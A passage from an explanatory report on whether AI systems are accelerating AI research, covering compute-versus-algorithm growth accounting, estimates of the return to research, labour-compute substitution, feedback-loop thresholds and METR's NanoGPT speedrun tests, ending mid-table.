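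Anthropic's test for Opus 5 was whether there had been a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration", and it found none. Its internal measures showed a meaningful speed-up, largest on well-defined tasks and concentrated in engineering work more than in research judgement, but no sudden change when staff began to use Opus 5. Anthropic publishes only some of these measures, for competitive reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how far the speed-up fell short of a doubling.

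Requiring a "sustained" change helps avoid mistaking one strong model for a new trend. But it also makes the test slower, and Anthropic says it wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop. A model must first help with research, that research must produce a successor, and several successors may have to appear before a steeper slope can be distinguished from a single jump. If AI assistance did double the pace of progress, confirming this with the AECI might take many months.

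In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, again found the model well below the level of the company's human researchers. Anthropic described the model's ability to speed up internal research as "in line with current trends", and METR's findings from external testing were consistent with that assessment. By then, a model could be on trend and still be speeding up research more each month, so the finding doesn't establish how close Anthropic was to a doubling.

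## How much of past progress came from compute and how much from better algorithms?

Larger training runs account for roughly a third to a half of the recent rise in AI capability, according to a simple calculation from public data. Analysts usually attribute the rest to better algorithms, but they cannot observe this remainder directly. It also includes better training data, errors in the compute figures, and gains that appeared only because training runs got larger.

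### Growth accounting

Economists have the same problem when they ask why a country has become richer. They count workers and machines, estimate how much extra output these should have produced, and call the remainder productivity growth, or the Solow residual. The remainder also includes the effects of any inputs they didn't count.

Ho and colleagues apply this method to AI with the formula

C = k · ln T + b,

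where C is a model's capability, T is its training compute, k is the gain from one natural-log unit of compute, and b is everything else that makes the model better. From one year to the next,

ΔC = k · Δ ln T + Δb.

The first term is the contribution of compute, and Δb is the residual. Dividing Δb by k gives the growth in algorithmic efficiency, A, because Δb/k is the extra compute, in log units, that would have raised capability by the same amount.

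On their scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, it grew by 1.50 log units. k averages 0.168 across comparisons of models that share a recipe, so compute contributed 0.25 units a year and left 0.30 unexplained. Dividing that remainder by k gives 1.77 log units, so algorithmic efficiency rose almost sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues also get sixfold by calculating b separately for each leading model.

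The answer depends heavily on k, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three Llama families:

| Slope k | Gain from compute | Residual | Compute's share | Yearly growth of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 33% | 22-fold |
| 0.168 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 46% | 6-fold |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 55% | 3.5-fold |

The split of credit between compute and algorithms changes only moderately, but the growth of A changes sixfold. A lower slope leaves a larger residual and raises the compute needed to match each unit of it.

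### How fast the inputs have grown

The figure of 4.5-fold for training compute is the middle of Epoch AI's long-run range, and the pace may have changed recently.

Research compute is harder to track. Cunningham and colleagues assume that experimental compute has tripled every year, roughly in line with the world's stock of AI chips. They report that OpenAI and Chinese companies all spend most of their research and development compute on work other than final training runs. But those reports describe single points in time, and no public data series shows how any laboratory's research compute has grown. Total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, though not all of them are researchers.

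OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues still assume that this share is small compared with experiments and staff.

### Estimates from threefold to twentyfold a year

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and others. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and concluded that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given performance fell about threefold a year, a 22,000-fold reduction over roughly a decade.

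Another method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it at different dates, and measure how quickly their training compute fell. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did this in 2025 and found a median drop of 16-fold a year. This is a "catch-up" rate, because it measures how much less compute later developers need to match an existing capability.

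Anson Ho, lead author on both the 2024 study and the later work with capability scores, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess for all stages of training was tenfold a year, though he suggested that his answer could vary from day to day.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly growth of A | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | Statistical model, pre-training only | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
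| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model, mostly pre-training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Slopes from models that share a recipe | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across families) |
| Scher, 2025 | Matched capability levels | 16-fold, overall guess 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement, all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The ranges overlap so much that the estimates don't really contradict each other, and they agree that reaching the same capability takes several times less compute each year. A simple comparison between two models supports this. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this implies a two- to fivefold efficiency gain per year.

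### Why the estimates differ so much

The largest statistical problem is that compute and calendar time rose together. Suppose training compute grows by exactly 1.50 log units a year and algorithms add r units of capability a year. The capability trend then reveals only the sum:

0.55 = 1.50 · k + r.

The overall trend in AI capability doesn't show how much progress came from compute and how much from better algorithms. Let k be the capability gained per unit of log compute, and r the capability gained each year from better algorithms. If k is 0.10 and r is 0.40, algorithmic efficiency grows 55-fold a year. If k is 0.30 and r is 0.10, it grows only 1.4-fold, yet both pairs of values fit the trend perfectly. Comparing models trained with the same recipe avoids this problem because only compute varies, but the data are limited, with only four models in each of the three Llama families.

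Estimates also depend on the statistical method. Using the same capability scores, Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress at 20-fold a year with an ordinary regression and about tenfold a year by directly comparing matched models. Matched comparisons can also be badly wrong when they use only a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain over a year would give 5 to the power 12, or 244 million-fold.

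Parker Whitfill found a different weakness in the 2024 study, whose model assumed that all laboratories had equally good algorithms at any given date. If the laboratories with the largest training runs also had unusually good or bad methods, the model would overestimate or underestimate compute's contribution. Anson Ho accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower than his study estimated.

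The studies also measure different things. Some count only pre-training, while others include part of the later training stages, where reasoning models made large gains. Some exclude distilled models, which are small models trained on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation can make algorithms look extremely efficient. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of BERT's capability with 3% of BERT's training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

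Even estimates that agree may not confirm each other, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three published rates, all of which imply that costs halve every six to eight months. Two are for the cost of training a model, but the third is for the cost of running one, and the essay attributes that decline mostly to distillation.

### Which inventions produced the gains?

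If algorithmic efficiency had improved tenfold a year, it would have risen about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Anson Ho found this hard to believe because the two models' designs are not very different.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a system to measure its contribution. They used a small Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, with 3.6 million adjustable values. They swapped one component at a time and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error.

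No single component cut the compute needed by as much as a factor of two. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the network's internal signals before each processing step instead of after it. A better optimiser, the rule for adjusting the model's internal values during training, gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a better way to encode word order gave a 1.44-fold gain. Changing how the learning rate falls during training made a difference of less than 5%.

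The gains also did not multiply. Four changes whose separate savings multiply to 3.55-fold reduced compute by only 1.33-fold when combined, or 2.7-fold when the researchers compared individual training runs instead of fitted trends. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold saving. Adding rough estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and networks that use only some of their parts at a time raised the total to about 76-fold. That is about 1/290 of the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study.

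To find the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether some inventions help more as compute grows. They compared the Transformer with its main predecessor, the LSTM, which reads text in order and carries a running memory. They trained both at many sizes and fitted the reducible prediction error, the part that better models can eliminate:

- Transformer error = 86.2 · T^(−0.093)
- LSTM error = 39.7 · T^(−0.067)

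As compute rises, the Transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's. To match a Transformer trained with compute T, an LSTM needs compute proportional to T^(0.093/0.067), or about T^1.39, so every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high error level to 29-fold at a lower one. A Transformer with older components improved with scale almost as fast as the modern version, which suggests that the smaller inventions reduced the compute needed by a roughly constant factor.

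A change in how developers divide their compute also mattered more in larger training runs. A developer can use a given amount of compute on a larger network or on more text. An influential rule from 2020 favoured larger networks, but work in 2022 showed that both should grow at the same rate (the "Chinchilla" rule). The researchers calculated from published scaling laws, without training models to measure it, that a run following the old rule uses 1.2 times as much compute as necessary at 10^20 arithmetic operations, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 times at 10^24.

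For a typical notable model of 2023, with 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the complete account is:

| Change | Compute saved | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of network size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

This is about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, somewhat below the 2.5-fold that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the frontier. For a training run of 10^16 operations, the same inventions might cut the compute needed only 20-fold over the whole period. Hardware following Moore's law would have improved by more than that in ten years.

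These totals are very uncertain. The researchers ran their final experiments on eight graphics chips over three days, with runs about 100,000 times smaller than the models they wanted to explain. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the results at 10^16 operations held fixed. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTM, since few researchers have studied how to scale it. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in these checks, so that finding is more reliable than the total.

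### When larger training runs look like better algorithms

Analysts usually assume that algorithms multiply the value of compute equally at every scale, so that C = A · T, where C is capability (measured so that doubling effective compute doubles it), A is the quality of algorithms, and T is compute. They then calculate A as C/T. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with their extreme case, C = min(A, T) · T, where raising A above T adds no capability unless compute also increases.

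Suppose the extreme case is true and excellent algorithms, with A = 1,000, already exist. The developer simply trains larger models:

| Training compute T | True A | Capability C | A as the analyst calculates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Nobody has discovered a better algorithm, but the analyst reports a 100-fold improvement in algorithms. If compute had stopped growing at 100, this apparent progress would have stopped too.

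The Transformer is a milder real case. Researchers invented it in 2017, but its measured advantage over the LSTM kept growing as developers scaled it up. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison matters, using a series of ever larger models with the same design, a Transformer in which only some parts are active at a time. The models gain 63% in algorithmic efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but nothing when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because the researchers assume a constant twofold advantage over it.

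Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates how much algorithmic efficiency would have improved without compute growth. Using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, it puts the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold with the actual growth in compute, but only 155-fold with training runs fixed at 10^18 operations. At that fixed scale, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer.

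Cunningham and colleagues argue that algorithmic progress might not almost stop if compute stopped growing. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large training runs, rather than methods that make the best use of a fixed budget, because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing for a long time, people or AI systems could look for methods that suit a fixed budget, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent.

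This reply is plausible but untested, because the leading developers have never worked under a lasting limit on compute. Larger runs may also make good ideas easier to recognise. Forethought points out that at today's scale even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM, while at small scale its advantage could be hard to notice. A developer with fixed compute would lose some of this help in recognising good ideas.

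The methods behind recent progress may also depend on scale. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already solves some problems, because otherwise there are no successes to reinforce. Forethought therefore expects it to work better on larger models, though no study has yet measured how much compute it saves at different scales.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

The residual also includes the quality of training data. Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data explains most of the residual, although he thinks new network designs and optimisers have recently begun to contribute more. Developers have moved from lightly filtered web pages to carefully selected text, much of it written by other models for particular purposes. Anson Ho finds the argument partly persuasive but notes that some studies still found very fast progress after excluding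 models trained on synthetic data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations per run, six years of better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and six years of better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. On a log scale, better data accounted for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

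The separate gains from the newest recipe and the newest dataset multiply to about 44-fold, but using both together improved efficiency by only about 15-fold in total, or 1.57-fold a year. That is barely better than the new data alone, so the separate gains can't simply be combined to explain past progress.

The result may also be specific to small models. Removing poor text helps a small model a lot because its capacity is limited. A large model can learn from much more text, and aggressive filtering may leave so little that the same material is repeated too often in training. Patel and Han add that better recipes may have been valuable mainly for keeping very large training runs stable, which their small runs could not show.

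Counting better data as algorithmic progress also hides the human labor and compute that produced the data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and much of what such companies sell comes from paid human experts. When a large model writes the training text for a smaller one, analysts usually leave the larger model's compute out of the smaller model's total. This understates compute and overstates algorithmic progress, because the developer used compute to create the data.

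### Missing compute figures since 2024

Leading developers have mostly stopped publishing how much compute they use to train their models. Cunningham and colleagues describe the data since 2024 as scarce, and figures for the later stages of training are rarer still. Estimates of how much progress came from compute and how much from algorithms are therefore weakest for the years when AI might have begun to speed up research.

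If an analyst misestimates the newest model's training compute, their estimate of algorithmic progress will be off by the same factor in the opposite direction. Suppose efficiency rose sixfold in a year. An analyst who puts the model's compute at a third of its true value will report an 18-fold gain, while one who puts it at three times the true value will report only a twofold gain. Either error could be mistaken for a change in the pace of research.

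Anson Ho believes that capabilities improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, most likely because of better data. If he is right, a decomposition that assumes compute kept growing at its old rate underestimates how much algorithms and data contributed that year. But outsiders can't confirm his view without the developers' figures.

### Why a perfect split would not give the feedback exponent

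Even if every developer published its training compute and analysts could separate the contribution of algorithms exactly, they would know how fast algorithms improved but not who or what improved them.

On the estimates above, algorithmic efficiency rose between 3,000-fold and 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, even though AI systems could do very little research for most of that time. People produced the gains, with ever more staff and ever larger experiments. A sixfold yearly gain today could have the same causes, or AI systems could be responsible for part of it by writing code, running experiments and generating data. We can't tell which from the split between compute and algorithms, because it would be the same in both cases.

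If compute accounted for a large share of past progress, that would not rule out feedback either, since revenue from better models can pay for larger training runs. To estimate the feedback exponent, researchers need to know how algorithmic progress responds to staff, experiments and AI assistance. That requires data on research inputs, or tests that vary AI assistance on fixed hardware.

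## How strong is the feedback according to data on research inputs?

Estimates from research inputs fall on both sides of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, mainly because only some count compute. Analysts who count only researchers often find that the loop could sustain itself once AI does all the research. Those who also count experimental compute, and hold it fixed, find a much weaker loop. A calibration from September 2026 puts today's loop at a little over half the threshold, which is probably an overestimate.

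### The return to research

The return to research is the number of times algorithmic efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. Analysts can estimate it from two growth rates. The earlier equation for algorithmic progress also holds for research effort as a whole, R:

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ · g_R − β · g_A

Here λ measures how strongly the rate of discovery responds to effort, and β how quickly discoveries get harder. When algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate, the left side is zero, and rearranging gives

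return to research = λ / β = g_A / g_R.

If efficiency doubles every year while effort doubles every two years, the return is 2.

Steady growth isn't enough to estimate λ and β separately, because any pair with the same ratio fits. But the ratio is enough to locate the threshold, since the earlier condition for AI researchers, λ greater than β, means a return (λ/β) above 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates both sides of that threshold. Suppose AI takes over all the research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and efficiency first doubles in one month. With a return of 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold within a year. With a return of 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

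The ratio of growth rates underestimates the return while efficiency growth is speeding up and overestimates it while efficiency growth is slowing down. In the earlier example where experiments tripled every year, the true return was 1, but the ratio would have been 0.46 at the start, 0.72 after one year and 0.88 after two.

### Estimates from other fields

Bloom, Jones and colleagues treat economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. They found that in many fields research effort was rising substantially while productivity was falling sharply. Their figures for the American economy imply a return of about 0.32, so research effort has to grow about 3% for technology to grow 1%.

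*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares the simple ratio of growth rates with fuller estimates made by fitting the growth equation and a model of random noise to the data.

| Field | Measure of effort | Simple ratio | Fuller estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | Researchers | 0.27 | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |
| Computer chess | Tests run per day | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
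| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 (90%) |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 (90%) |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 (90%) |
| Logic solvers (SAT) | Authors of papers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 (90%) |

Chess has the best data and shows that the simple ratio can be badly wrong. The efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, grew by 55% a year, while the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23% a year. The ratio of these growth rates is 2.4, almost three times the fuller estimate. With the fitted exponents, a gap between actual and steady growth would take nearly eight years to halve, but the record covers only eleven years. The record also includes a sudden jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network. In AI, where effort grows much faster, the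 gap would halve in about a year and a half with the same exponents.

Chess is also the only field in the table where the measure of effort counts experiments instead of people. Its return is probably below 1, though the margin of error is too wide to be sure.

The researchers had only one average rate of progress for each of the four fields at the bottom of the table, so those results depend partly on their starting assumptions. The results also depend on who counts as a contributor. In a young field, a narrow count of specialists grows much faster than a broad count that includes neighbouring fields, and faster growth in effort lowers the estimated return.

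The small standard error on the figure for the American economy assumes that more research speeds up progress, and the data barely support that assumption. Technology and the number of researchers rose together so closely that 67 years of data contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent years would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ was zero, which would mean the extra researchers achieved nothing. Few people would believe that, but the reasons for rejecting it come from outside the data.

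### Does effort drive progress, or progress drive effort?

All these estimates assume that changes in effort cause changes in progress, but progress can also affect effort. If a breakthrough draws researchers into a field while further discoveries are still easy, effort and progress rise together, and the newcomers seem more productive than they are. The bias is reversed if laboratories assign more people to a problem when progress stalls, because extra effort then coincides with slow progress.

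Economists usually deal with this by looking for an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing effort, such as a research grant awarded by lottery. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument for chess and found none they trusted, so even their best estimate could be too high or too low.

A third factor can also raise both effort and progress. If discoveries get easier for an outside reason at the rate g_θ, steady growth gives

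g_A / g_R = λ / β + g_θ / (β · g_R),

so the ratio overstates the return to research. In AI, the most important outside factor is compute. An analyst who counts only people leaves it out.

Forethought adjusts for this by judgement, starting from the estimates in the table and giving most weight to computer vision. It raises the return by up to a factor of two each for improvements made after the main stage of training and for new capabilities that efficiency figures don't measure, which gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because compute grew throughout the period behind those estimates. The threshold is in the middle of this range, so the estimate doesn't settle whether the feedback is strong enough to exceed it.

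### What happens when compute counts as an input

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used OpenAI's inputs since late 2022 to calculate the effect of compute. In natural-log units per year, OpenAI's staff grew by about 0.85 and its compute by about 1.3. For algorithmic efficiency they used 1.1, which is threefold yearly growth, the low end of published estimates. With labour as the only input, the return would be 1.1 / 0.85, or 1.29. That is above the threshold, but it includes discoveries that came from running more experiments rather than from adding researchers.

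To count both inputs, one can weight each by its share of research spending. The reasoning is that a laboratory that gained more from an extra million dollars of chips than from an extra million of salaries would shift its budget until the two were equally useful. At that point, an input's share of the budget equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to it. OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which would make compute's share 59%. Counting only research staff, and including equity and other research costs, raises it to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used two-thirds:

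g_R = 2/3 · 1.3 + 1/3 · 0.85 = 1.15

return to research = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

If AI does all the research but the stock of chips is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers no longer doubles research effort, because labour has a weight of only one-third. The return to labour alone is 0.96 / 3, or about 0.32, so leaving out compute would overstate that return by a factor of four. For the loop to sustain itself on fixed chips, the return to all inputs together would have to exceed 3.

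This conclusion holds under fairly large changes to the figures. The return to labour is 0.40 if compute's share is 59%, and 0.23 if it is 75%. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho later estimated, the return is 0.67. For the return to reach 1, efficiency would have to grow about 30-fold a year, which is within the wide published ranges but above every central estimate.

### Why the loop might still be strong

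Ho and Whitfill point out that OpenAI also benefits from academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than at OpenAI. Including academic staff and compute would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimated return. The size of the change is unclear because nobody has good data on academic research compute.

Forethought correctly argues that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, they could run far more experiments on the same chips. But Ho and Whitfill's measured return already includes this benefit, because algorithms were improving in this way during the years they studied. Adding it again would count it twice.

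Forethought's other replies are stronger because they describe how AI systems doing research could get more out of each experiment than people have. These systems could catch errors before a run starts, stop it once the result is clear, and choose the most informative tests. They could also learn more from small runs. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Or they could concentrate on work that needs few large experiments, such as improving the instructions and tools for existing models.

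Such researchers would be better as well as more numerous, but the calculation above accounts only for their number. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one exceptional researcher is worth when both have the same chips. A large enough advantage in quality could make up for a low weight on labour.

But some corrections suggest that the feedback is weaker. As Forethought acknowledges, growing compute used to give researchers new easy discoveries at each scale, and these would stop if compute stopped growing. The growth equation also sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that enough AI researchers could make years of progress in minutes. In practice, some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

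### Can more researchers replace missing compute?

Using the weight of one-third means assuming that labour can partly replace compute, and that the weight stays the same however many researchers there are. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Here, σ is the percentage by which a laboratory raises its ratio of compute to staff when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour.

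Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how much depends on this number. Their conditions for explosive growth on fixed chips, restated for the return to research, are:

| Substitution between labour and compute | Return needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Easy (σ above 1) | above 1 |
| Intermediate (σ equal to 1), with compute's weight at two-thirds | above 3 |
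| Hard (σ below 1) | no return is high enough if discoveries keep getting harder |

Adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips pushes research effort towards a ceiling if labour is hard to substitute for compute. If substitution is easy, a large enough workforce can manage with little compute, despite the low weight on labour.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 yearly observations. They then measured how each company's ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

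The baseline model gave σ = 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. In another model, research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute. The estimate was then σ = −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

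The opposite answers come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as one would expect if compute and researchers' labor were easy to substitute for each other. But models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The companies kept paying for experiments anyway, which suggests they had no good alternative.

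The data are too weak to decide between the models. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used one-third as much compute for research as for training in every year. They based this ratio on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. A constant error in the ratio would not distort either estimate, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both.

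The assumption weakens the model with near-frontier experiments most, because it keeps the number of possible experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount varied with prices. Whitfill and Wu argue that adding training compute should not have changed the estimate if the baseline model were correct. This would normally be a good argument, but it is less convincing here because they calculated research compute from training compute.

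Reverse causation is a problem here too, because a company that expands quickly can drive up researchers' wages. Even a perfect estimate would describe human researchers working with the compute that companies chose to give them. It might not hold for millions of AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips.

### The threshold of 15% per ECI point

All the estimates so far concern a future in which AI does most or all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues also asked how strong the loop is today. They write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three terms:

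return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The calculation uses a return to research of 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute have each roughly tripled every year. Capability rises by 6.5 ECI points per natural-log unit of efficiency. The response of research effort to capability must therefore exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

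If a model that is one ECI point better raises research effort by 15%, then with a return of 1, algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by 15% too, which adds about one more point. If effort rises by less than 15%, each round adds less than the one before.

For comparison, the economists calculated how much effort each point has added so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. The economists assume that AI gave no clear speed-up at that time. For the more recent speed-up, they use the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a company survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or roughly 9% per point, which gives a feedback strength of 0.56, compared with a threshold of 1.

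### How much could the threshold move?

The 15% threshold is based on a low estimate of algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, the return rises from 1 to 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so the feedback would already be strong enough.

But this combination of figures cannot be right. At 6.5 points per log unit, tenfold growth would add 15 ECI points a year from algorithms alone, and the actual trend is 14 points from all sources. Efficiency can only have grown that fast if each log unit was worth fewer points, which raises the threshold again. What matters is how many points a year better algorithms add:

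threshold = growth of research effort / ECI points a year from better algorithms

If compute accounts for a third to a half of progress, algorithms add 7 to 9.3 points a year. With research effort tripling yearly, that puts the threshold between 12% and 16%. It would fall to 9% only if algorithms produced about nine-tenths of all progress, or if research effort grew much more slowly. The threshold would be higher on a fixed stock of chips if algorithms need growing compute to raise capability.

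### Is 9% too high or too low?

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Even if it were accurate, it would describe the productivity of staff, who are only one input to research. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of one-third on labour, a fourfold gain raises research effort by about 60%, or 3% per ECI point. Treating the fourfold gain as a gain in total research effort repeats the omitted-compute error, and correcting it reduces the strength of the loop from 0.56 to about 0.19.

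The economists describe another method that avoids surveys. Estimates from 2023 of how developers can trade training compute for inference compute imply that one ECI point is worth 15% to 30% more AI researchers. The effect on total effort is this figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. If that share were 10%, each point would add 1.5% to 3%. To reach the 15% threshold, laboratories would have to spend between half and all of their research budgets on AI labour. The estimates are old and combine studies of different tasks, but they also suggest that 9% is too high.

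However, an average can hide a recent rise. If the first eight of the 16 points each added 3%, the other eight must have added about 14% each to reach a fourfold gain. So on the survey's figures, the loop could now be close to the threshold even though its average strength is well below it. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect per point to be increasing, because recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones.

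### A hundredfold rise in AI labour

The calibration leaves out a hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding inference over the six months to July 2026. The share must have started below 1%. Cunningham and colleagues note that their estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024, before the rise. A return of 1 is therefore a reasonable description of the earlier period, but not necessarily of the present one.

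If total research compute also tripled over the year, the compute used for coding inference grew at a rate of about 10.3 log units a year. Even a small share of spending then has a large effect on the growth of research effort:

| AI inference as a share of research spending | Growth of research effort | Ratio if efficiency still triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 1.19 | 0.92 |
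| 5% | 1.56 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 2.02 | 0.54 |

With a share of 10%, the ratio falls by almost half. This can happen without any change in λ or β, because algorithmic efficiency takes time to respond to the extra effort. An analyst who assumed steady growth would interpret the fall as a collapse in the return to research.

Meanwhile, the feedback loop would strengthen, because a better model adds more to research effort when AI labour takes a larger share of research spending. If that share rose from 0.1% to 10%, the most each ECI point could add to research effort would rise from 0.03% to 3%. The simple ratio could therefore show falling returns just as AI began to matter in research. To correct for this, analysts would need the laboratories' unpublished figures for spending on AI labour over time.

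## How much does AI add to AI research when compute is held fixed?

The feedback loop gets stronger only if each better model adds more to research than the one before it. Suppose AI made research four times as fast, and every later model gave the same speed-up. Progress would be faster, but better models would not speed up research any further, so the feedback exponent would be the same as without AI. A speed-up that started at only 10% but grew with each model would raise the exponent. To estimate the feedback, researchers must therefore compare successive models on the same work with the same compute. Tests on fixed hardware come closest to this, and outsiders can run them without the labs' unpublished spending figures.

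### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The hardware (eight Nvidia H100 chips) and the target prediction error stay the same, so contributors can set a record only by improving the training procedure. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR (2026) used the contest to compare the cost of AI research with that of human research. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an AI agent working alone and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent does better than the person below that budget and worse above it.

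To estimate the human labor involved, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. These took 142 hours and improved the training time by 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and related discussions, then raised the estimates because the model had underestimated the six known cases. The final estimate was roughly 16 hours per 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

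The records probably took more work than METR counted. METR left out about 500 hours that one contributor spent in a year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, those hours add about 28 to each, more than the average of 24 hours that METR counted for the six records.

Each 1% gain took about the same number of hours of work as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the growth equation, this means β, which measures how quickly discoveries get harder, was close to zero. If that held for AI research in general, the return to research would be enormous. METR doubts that it holds over a wider range, and the estimates of hours are weak evidence. Contributors may also have had better AI tools for the later records, which would have hidden some of the rising difficulty.

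METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to cover both AI use and experiments, and started them from the 78th record, set in March 2026. It timed their solutions again after the runs to remove lucky measurements. Four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300, while the other two achieved nothing. The contest's maintainer also judged which changes from the two strongest models deserved to be added to the shared code.

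| Model | Confirmed speed-up | Expenditure horizon | Share of speed-up worth merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | none | $0 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 | about 50% |
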